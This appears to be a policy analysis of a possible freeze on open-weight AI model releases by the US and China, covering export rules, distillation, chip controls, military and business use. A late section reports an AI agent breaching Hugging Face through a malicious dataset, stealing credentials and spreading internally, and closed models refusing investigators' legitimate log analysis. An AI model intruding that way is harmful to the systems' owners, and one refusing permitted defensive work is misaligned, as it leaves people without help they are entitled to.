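### The talks in Beijing

Chinese officials were considering their own restrictions before K3 appeared. On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that they had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Commerce Ministry led the talks. Nusca (2026) adds in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and that officials discussed treating leaks or theft of the technology as national security offences.

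The controls discussed in China came closer to a release freeze than anything discussed in Washington, because they concerned what the country's own developers could publish. But the discussions were at an early stage. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, with nothing decided.

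The ministry also had no legal way to carry out the stricter options. According to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), no existing regulation gave officials a standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could have it. Trivium China suggests that Beijing had seen Washington controlling access to models like Claude Mythos and wanted the same ability.

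Later that month, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference with a speech that called for encouraging open source and sharing. The speech made a general freeze look unlikely, though it did not rule out restrictions on a few dangerous models.

Gradient Flow had predicted that the first real sign of a change would be how Chinese labs released their next models. Little changed by that test. Moonshot published the weights of K3 on 27 July, and Z.ai, one of the companies in the talks, published those of GLM-5.3 a month later.

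### What the Chinese draft requires

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export banned ones.

News reports gave different impressions of what this meant for open-weight models. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that China could restrict exports of models with two trillion weights or more, and that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that number. This suggests that the largest open models would need permission. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) emphasised that open-source exports would get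 simplified licensing and that the controls would not cover technology that was already public.

The ministry's own explanation, published in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), deals with these cases separately.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
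| Access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Light version running on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model installed elsewhere abroad | Ordinary licence |

So Moonshot would need a licence to publish a successor to K3.1 Pro of the same size, but it should get one by applying. World trade rules define "automatic licensing" of imports the same way, as approval of every application. The ministry says companies can "basically" export as soon as they report ("即报即出"), though "basically" leaves officials a little discretion. The claim that large models would need permission is therefore correct, but misleading if it implies that permission would be hard to get.

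Like American law, the draft restricts providing a model to a single foreign customer more tightly than publishing its weights. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers, but only an automatic one to release the weights for anyone to download.

Some models could still be banned. The draft prohibits the export of large models trained on what China calls its "core data", and automatic licensing presumably can't override a prohibition. It also prohibits technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts technology for finding software flaws with it. These two items seem to describe specialised tools, but officials could try to use them to stop a general model like GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks.

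One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a ministry website before exporting any of the listed technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the requirement also covers exports already under way. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites an announcement by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that the two developers had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, and that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed the registration. The companies had reported their plans, but there is no sign that anyone judged whether their models were safe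 to publish.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was a harder test because it is well above the size threshold and Moonshot published it in early November, after the duty began. It isn't clear whether Moonshot registered. But on 21 November People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated the model as the world's largest open one, so officials probably didn't oppose the release.

The same article shows what China would give up in a freeze. The industry ministry counts more than ten billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, and Chinese models had led OpenRouter's rankings for 29 weeks in a row. People's Daily also presents open weights as a way for developing countries to get advanced AI cheaply, a role that brings China influence abroad.

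Even so, the draft would give Beijing the legal means that Trivium China found it lacked in July. Developers of the largest models would have to apply for a licence before each release. The ministry could start a partial freeze just by no longer granting the licences automatically. It could probably do so quickly, since the registration duty took effect on the day the ministry announced it, with no comment period.

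### What governments could do in peace and in war

In peacetime the United States could limit the use of Chinese weights at home more easily than it could stop American companies from publishing their own. The government doesn't need a new law to decide what its agencies use. Conditions on hosting Chinese models would be more open to challenge. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely because of the data the app collected about Americans. A downloaded model can run on an American server without sending its developer any data, so the government would need a different argument, such as the risk of hidden sabotage.

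A peacetime order against one American model with dangerous cyber capabilities is plausible, especially after the June order to Anthropic. A freeze on all American weights is not plausible, because the government would have to rewrite the export rules and defend the change in court, over the opposition of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Going by the figures for November, such a freeze might not put the best open-weight model any further behind closed ones.

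China could impose a partial freeze in peacetime by administrative decision once the new catalogue is in force. Its officials would face much less resistance in court. Their reason to hold back is the commercial and diplomatic value of being the world's main supplier of open models, and the October measures suggest they still want that role. Freezing only the few strongest models would sacrifice less of that value than a general freeze, because most users can't run those models themselves and could keep buying access through an API.

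A joint freeze would need an agreement that neither government has proposed. AsiaOne reports that in September the two set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. Negotiations could start there. Compliance with a size threshold would be easy to check because any forbidden release would be public, but secret transfers to allies would be much harder to detect.

War between the United States and China would end most hope of an agreement, but it would make both countries more likely to stop releasing new weights. Each would have its own reasons to keep them from the other, and stronger powers over its companies. The United States could add a secrecy law or rely on voluntary restraint, and China could refuse licences. Two separate national freezes would have the same immediate effect on the lag as a joint one, but either government could end its own at any time.

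A freeze by every capable country is the least likely form, in peace or war. Each side's allies might join its freeze, but a neutral government would have little reason to restrict its own developers just as their strongest competitors stopped releasing models. If France stayed out of the war and let Mistral keep publishing, both sides could download its next model.

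## What a freeze would deny rival states and their AI laboratories

A laboratory behind the frontier can catch up by using its own chips and staff, copying published methods, training on the answers of stronger closed models, or building on weights that other developers have released. A freeze would prevent only the last of these, and only for new weights. It would therefore hurt a country that depends on other developers' weights far more than one that trains leading models itself, as China does.

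### Chips, staff and published methods

Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than the leading American ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage also limits how many ideas they can test.

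Skilled staff can make up for some of the shortage of chips. Moonshot reports that changes to the design and training of Kimi K3 made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into ability. Nathan Lambert, who had met some of the Kimi team in China, writes in the newsletter Interconnects that Chinese companies long had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training. Epoch AI still doubts that laboratories with few chips can invent faster than those with many. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, also came from companies with plenty of computing power.

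Copying is easier than inventing. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Ideas also move from universities to companies. Lambert traces one such idea, a way for models to handle long texts with less computation, to researchers who introduced it in late 2024. By mid-2026, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's latest Qwen models used related designs.

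Under a freeze on weights, labs could still publish papers like these. The freeze would withhold some information, because published weights come with the code needed to run them, and that code shows how the model is built even where the paper is vague. A government at war would probably restrict papers too, but through a separate measure.

### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. In the strict form of the technique, the student model learns from the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token, not just from the token in the answer. A company that sells a closed model can withhold those probabilities, but anyone with the weights can calculate them.

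DeepSeek used the simpler form, training on saved answers, to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The training data came to only about 4 billion tokens.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory approach frontier ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The savings vary widely between benchmarks, and distilled models may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on others. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings still has to run its own reinforcement learning. A closed company can also withhold its best model from anyone who might copy it.

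American complaints about distillation began well before K3. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of creating over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Brussels Times' *White House accuses China of clandestinely copying US AI*. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens (10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each), 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

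The accusation against K3 was more specific. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios of the White House as saying the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemns only large-scale, covert copying.

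China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June but soon withdrew it for 19 days, so Moonshot had about 18 days of public access before announcing K3 on 16 July. That could be enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, but most of K3's training must have happened earlier. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

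Soon after the announcement, Lambert concluded in Interconnects that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He thought Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic and had become good at it. He based this on K3's results and Moonshot's description of its design, which can't show what was in the training data. Epoch AI notes that he also thinks 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers could meaningfully improve a model's later training. So distillation may well have improved K3 without being the main reason it was good.

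It may matter more to Z.ai, which planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but it suggests that at least one leading Chinese laboratory still relies on closed American models.

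A release freeze would not stop this copying. Chinese developers distil Claude through accounts, which a freeze on weights would leave open. American companies would have to block those developers separately, as they are already trying to do.

### The rule on renting chips

The United States can slow Chinese laboratories more directly than a freeze would, by limiting their access to chips. Export controls stop them from importing Nvidia's best chips, so some have rented the same chips in data centres in other countries. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to stop these rentals (BIS, 2026).

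Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them:

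12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading chips across sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

A Chinese company could still run a large model on 760 chips, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 for K3. Training a new one would be much harder. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-class machines.

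Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. The effect on the average lag is easy to estimate if every new model is still two months behind on the day it appears. The average lag is then those two months plus half the interval between releases:

average lag with six months between releases = 2 + 6 / 2 = 5 months

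average lag with twelve months between releases = 2 + 12 / 2 = 8 months

This is a rough illustration. Moonshot also publishes smaller updates between major releases, such as K3.1 Pro, and other Chinese companies release models too. But a laboratory with fewer chips would probably be more than two months behind on release day.

Chinese developers may find ways around the chip shortage. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company said that a new design lets it perform like models three or four times the size. Even so, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes an industry under pressure from both the American government and American competitors.

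Moonshot publishes the strongest open-weight models, so the US rule tightening chip controls could slow progress for everyone who downloads them. For users outside China, the rule would then work like a partial freeze on Chinese releases, even though nobody had banned them. The same rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's export category for model weights.

### If only the United States stopped

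An American freeze would currently deny China models that are weaker than its own. A laboratory that can train Kimi K3.1 Pro has little use for Amazon's weaker Ergo. Some American projects are valuable for their methods. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. But a Chinese team would learn more from Ai2's published account of how it did this than from the weights.

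A few years ago, a freeze would have denied China more. In 2024 Chinese military researchers described ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence and answering military questions, which they had built from a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama. Several of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that they fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised.

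It isn't clear how good ChatBIT was. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based model, on two scores that compare a model's wording with reference answers, and that it gave a better answer to a question about the US Army Research Laboratory. Vicuna was a free chatbot from early 2023, so it was not a demanding comparison. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Reuters found no evidence that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

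Later documents show the army turning to Chinese models. The 2024 entries below are research papers. The 2025 entries are requests to suppliers, which show what a unit wanted but not what it received.

| Date | Chinese organisation | Model | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Academy of Military Science | Llama, 13 billion weights | Intelligence and military questions | Pomfret and Pang |
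| 2024 | AVIC, an aircraft maker | Llama 2 | Radar jamming in simulated air combat | Cheung |
| 2024 | Norinco, an arms maker | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Simulated forces for training | Cheung |
| March 2025 | Army unit in Anhui | DeepSeek | Cyber training range with automated attacks | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Army research laboratory | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
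| August 2025 | Army unit | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images | McFaul and Bresnick |

The 2025 requests are reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick), which draws on thousands of the army's AI-related procurement documents. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents that explicitly asked for DeepSeek-based tools within about six months. Taipei Times (2025) reports that in a smaller set of tenders seen by Reuters, a dozen mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Qwen. These numbers are small for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Some Chinese military researchers also complained of erratic response times and tests on too few samples.

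An American freeze would have prevented very little of this. Both accounts of ChatBIT call its base model Llama 2, but the details fit the first LLaMA, which Meta introduced in February 2023 and trained on about one trillion tokens. If that was the base, a ban on publishing would not have stopped its spread, because its weights leaked within days. A freeze from June 2023 would have stopped Llama 2, which came out in July, but the two arms makers could have used Qwen-14B, which Alibaba published in September. Their papers appeared in 2024, so they might not have lost any time.

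American weights probably remained in use for longer than the model names in the table indicate. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 is Meta's Llama 3.3 trained further on R1's answers, and is probably the "DeepSeek-70B" that the army laboratory wanted. A freeze before Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024 would have denied the laboratory that model. But DeepSeek could have used an earlier Llama or a large Qwen as the base, and the laboratory had also asked for a Qwen model.

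McFaul and Bresnick conclude instead from the documents that anything that slows China's commercial laboratories will eventually slow its army, because those laboratories make the country's best models and the army buys or downloads them. They use this to argue for limits on chips. The same reasoning does not support an American freeze on weights, because Chinese laboratories no longer need American weights to keep up.

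### If only China stopped

A Chinese freeze would deny the rest of the world the strongest open-weight models, but companies such as DeepSeek could still supply new weights to the Chinese army under contract. The army might gain an advantage, since foreign armed forces could no longer download the same models.

Chinese laboratories would keep their own models but could lose access to one another's new ones. DeepSeek built the smaller, distilled versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen, and under a freeze it would need Alibaba's permission to do the same with a new version of Qwen. Small companies would suffer most unless the government made the large ones share their models.

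The laboratories would also lose the benefits that made them publish. Lambert thinks most of them did so to get users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. A freeze would cut off most of the help that comes from developers abroad.

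In the United States, the main losers would be companies that build products on cheap Chinese models. Cursor used Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb has said it uses Qwen, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Beneath the Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models and would mostly lose a source of ideas. Epoch AI points out that large laboratories can copy small ones too, especially when the small ones publish their models.

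### If both stopped

A joint freeze by the United States and China would leave their laboratories with their own models but cut off countries that train no leading models from new open weights. It would therefore hold back Iran or North Korea more than the United States or China. Iran and North Korea could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, and China could quietly give them newer weights. The United States could do the same for its allies.

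Neutral countries would have a harder choice. Brazil or Indonesia could buy access to closed models, but the supplier's government might end it at a day's notice, as the US government did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. They could also download Mistral's next models, if France stayed out of the freeze, or improve weights released before the freeze themselves.

Improving old weights takes chips, which the November rule has made harder to get. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the United States fears buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so a Malaysian university needs a licence even where an American cloud company in Malaysia may not. During a freeze, these countries would therefore match a smaller share of the frontier's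 progress and fall behind faster.

### What governments learn from weights and from silence

Published weights also let a government test a rival's model on its own computers. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes one such test, in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Testers who have the weights know exactly which version they are testing, and the developer never sees their questions. They can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards and see what it could do for an attacker. They can also count its weights, which helps them estimate how much computing power was used to train it.

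Testing through an API is possible but less reliable, because the developer can read the questions, change the model or close the account. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but a Chinese company would be very unlikely to keep serving American government testers during a war.

A Chinese freeze would leave American officials much less certain about what China's models could do. Chinese officials would lose less from an American freeze, because they already can't examine the weights of the strongest American models.

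A halt in publishing can reveal information. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery about uranium fission that he and a colleague had published in 1940. He found no response, and noticed that prominent American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

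The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that autumn, partly because of Flyorov's letter and partly because of reports from spies in Britain. American physicists had agreed to stop publishing fission research to keep it from Germany, but their silence had alerted Flyorov in the Soviet Union.

An announced freeze on all weights would reveal much less, because everyone would know why the releases had stopped, and governments already know that AI might matter in a war. A quiet, selective freeze could reveal more. If Z.ai kept publishing models but suddenly held back those that were good at cyberattacks, American analysts could guess roughly how capable those models were. They could easily guess wrong, though, since companies also hold models back for commercial reasons.

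### Whether an American freeze would give China other countries' markets

If American companies stopped publishing weights and Chinese ones did not, developers in other countries would have even more reason to build on Chinese models. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the American think tank RAND has described open models as a form of soft power and urged Washington to support American ones. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping committed China to open source and to spreading AI around the world, so Chinese companies would probably be glad to supply those developers.

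The size of the loss is hard to judge because nobody measures these markets well. Chinese models went from 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later, according to War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). Those figures closely resemble OpenRouter's, which cover only a small part of the world's AI use. Most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through OpenRouter. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) compares visits to American and Chinese AI websites from 135 countries, but website visits don't show who runs a downloaded model privately.

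The argument is also weaker than it sounds, because a release freeze would not stop American companies from selling closed models abroad. They would give up only the market for open weights, where Chinese developers already lead. The main loss would be the customers that Meta, Amazon and others might have won back. Some of those customers could be hard to recover after a war, once they had spent years building software around Qwen or Kimi.

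A wartime government might accept that cost. Washington already gives up some sales for security in peacetime, as it does with the new chip licences for Brazil, Singapore and other friendly countries. But a wartime government would want something in return, and at present an American freeze would deny China almost nothing. A freeze would be much easier to justify if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of China's best, such as one at the level of Claude Fable 5.2.

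If China also stopped releasing open-weight models, it could not use new ones to take over the market. Developers elsewhere would have to choose among American and Chinese closed models, open weights already released, and whatever France or another country still published.

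## What a freeze would deny hobbyists and businesses

Hobbyists and most businesses depend on model weights that others release, as do countries without a leading laboratory. But most of these hobbyists and businesses, unlike a rival state, could buy access to a closed model instead.

### How far home computers trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best closed ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

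The researchers first worked out how large a model each card could hold. They assumed weights compressed to about four bits, a text of about 8,000 tokens, and some memory for the running software. For a 27-billion-weight model on the older RTX 4090, the total in binary gigabytes is:

13.6 for weights + 6.6 for text + 2.0 for software = 22.2

The card has 22.4, so the model barely fits. The study set the limit at 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the best open-weight models under the limit and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines.

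| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | General ability | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

The first three results overlap because the index includes the two tests listed below it. The longer lag on LM Arena may be closer to what users experience, since Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. But the small models were gaining 125 rating points a year there, compared with 80 for frontier models.

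Reasoning models also need more memory than the study assumed. Epoch AI notes that some write 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6. By the same arithmetic, the largest model an RTX 5090 can run would shrink from about 40 billion weights to about 25 billion.

Epoch AI had not updated the study by late November 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), which tracks the best open-weight model that runs at a usable speed on Apple's most expensive laptop. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout the period, but the best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. These scores are for the full models, and compressed copies do slightly worse.

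The figures in between are less reliable. The score listed for March 2025 is 14, although a model that scored 16 was already available. The list also leaves out QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from that month that did far better than earlier models of its size in Epoch AI's data. Progress was probably steadier than the laptop scores suggest.

The models that home users could run were still well behind the frontier in September 2026. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that ran on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the best model overall, while the best that ran on one server scored 10 points below.

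### What hobbyists would lose and keep

If new releases had been frozen in October 2025, the best model the laptop could run in May 2026 would have scored 33 instead of 47. Nearly all of that improvement came from new models. The top model in May, DeepSeek V4 Flash, needed a new kind of compression to fit on the laptop, but Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 with ordinary compression and took up 15 gigabytes.

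News coverage concentrates on very large models like Kimi K3, which don't fit on any gaming graphics card, but hobbyists depend on much smaller releases that few other people notice. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company that publishes a guide to models for home use, changed its recommendations for general chat, coding and users on a budget between January and July 2026. *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* describes trying several families of small models and finding none of them very productive until Qwen3.6 appeared.

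A full freeze would stop these small releases even if the government were worried only about large ones, whereas a size threshold would still allow the small ones.

Better software can't fully replace new models. Ahmad Osman forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, so the card's 32 gigabytes would hold only about a third of a bit per weight. The compression used for V4 Flash keeps about two bits for most of its weights. The forecast therefore depends on someone publishing a new, smaller model, which a full freeze would prevent.

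During a freeze, patient users could still run larger old models. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an experimental program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of memory. The program is slow, but programmers could keep improving it.

Hobbyists could also keep using any model they had already downloaded, privately and offline, and pay only for hardware and electricity. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who use an offline model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants. The model would work as well as before, but under a strict freeze its developers could not send the farmers a version trained to recognise a new disease.

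Hobbyists who care only about ability could switch to a closed model, and many probably already use one. Those who want to keep their prompts private would lose the most, because they would have to choose between privacy and newer abilities.

### How much businesses use open-weight models

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

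Closed models were more common in finished products. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in software that customers or staff use, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Since 79% of all the developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

The open models' rate among professional developers stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes, while the closed models' rate rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. SlashData concludes that money and expertise can't be the main obstacle, since large companies have plenty of both. One possible reason for the gap is that closed suppliers offer the security certificates and data guarantees that large companies want.

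Only 17% of the developers in Mozilla's breakdown complained that open models weren't good enough. More mentioned infrastructure costs, security, maintenance or the difficulty of deployment. SlashData therefore expects better tools to do more for production use than better models would. A freeze would not stop anyone from building those tools. But developers gave these answers while new models were coming out every few months, and many more might complain about quality after two years without new ones.

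The survey covers only developers who were already adding AI to applications, so it leaves out companies that use AI just for office work. It also counts people rather than the amount of work or money involved, so a developer who tried an open model once in a test may count the same as one whose whole product depends on it.

OpenRouter ranks models by volume instead, and eight of its top ten for August 2026 were open-weight. In the week to 22 November, six of the top nine were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens.

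These numbers leave out usage bought directly from developers, usage on company servers and usage in consumer apps. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) explains that they also leave out requests that customers keep private. The missing usage is large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, or more than 280 trillion a week.

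High volume also doesn't mean high spending. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) finds that Chinese open models rose from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half by summer, and that the platform's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Customers may be sending large amounts of routine work to cheap models while paying closed companies for harder jobs.

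By 22 November, Chinese models had led in tokens on OpenRouter for 30 weeks, so their lead began around the start of May, about a week after DeepSeek released V4 Flash. On 3 August, DeepSeek took first place in requests from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. The shift began before 12 June, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models, so the timing fits a cheap new model better than a reaction to the order. The order also gave businesses another reason to use open models, and it may have persuaded some to keep one in reserve.

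### How open weights hold down prices

Any hosting company can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the others. Open models also limit what companies with closed models can charge, because customers can switch to an open one that is almost as good.

In September 2026, the best open model was three points below the best closed one on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla. An open model two points below Claude Fable 5 cost 30% as much as Fable 5. If both comparisons use the same open model, the best closed model cost half as much as Fable 5, so closed companies also compete with one another on price.

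Some open models are far cheaper than closed ones. In the spring, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* suggests that these prices were subsidised. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

Under a freeze, hosts would still compete to serve old open models, but those models would compete less with closed ones as closed models pulled ahead. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that capable open models will destroy the profits of the leading closed laboratories, and a freeze would relieve those laboratories of much of that pressure. So even companies that have never used an open model could pay more for closed ones.

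Nobody has measured how much more hobbyists and businesses would pay under a freeze. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two years. Mozilla's figures show a slower fall. The cheapest model at GPT-4's level became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or about three times cheaper each year. At that rate, the same $100 of work would cost about $33 in a year and $11 in two.

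Prices would probably keep falling during a freeze, but more slowly. Chips and the software that runs models would still improve, and closed companies would still release cheap models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, led OpenRouter's ranking in mid-September. Prices would be higher than without a freeze mainly for new abilities that no open model has, where customers would have to rely on closed companies undercutting one another.

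Mozilla names Microsoft and Uber among the companies reconsidering their dependence on paid, closed AI tools as their bills grow.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Open weights also let a company do work that closed models refuse. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a company machine, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

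Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They first tried closed models through an API, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. They finished in hours what would normally have taken days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

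Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) notes how odd it was that an American company attacked by American models defended itself with a Chinese one.

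GLM-5.2 was only about a month old at the time. If a freeze had begun on 1 June, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model, such as Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of those might well have been good enough. GLM-5.2's advantages over Opus and Fable were that it did the work and ran on the company's own machines, not that it was more capable, and a freeze would not take those advantages away.

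The case is therefore stronger evidence for having an open-weight model ready than for needing the newest one. Hugging Face draws a similar lesson, though its business depends on people using open models. It says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Companies with closed models could solve part of the problem by giving trusted investigators versions that refuse less, but the investigators would still have to send those companies the stolen credentials.

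### What a business would lose at once, after a year and after two

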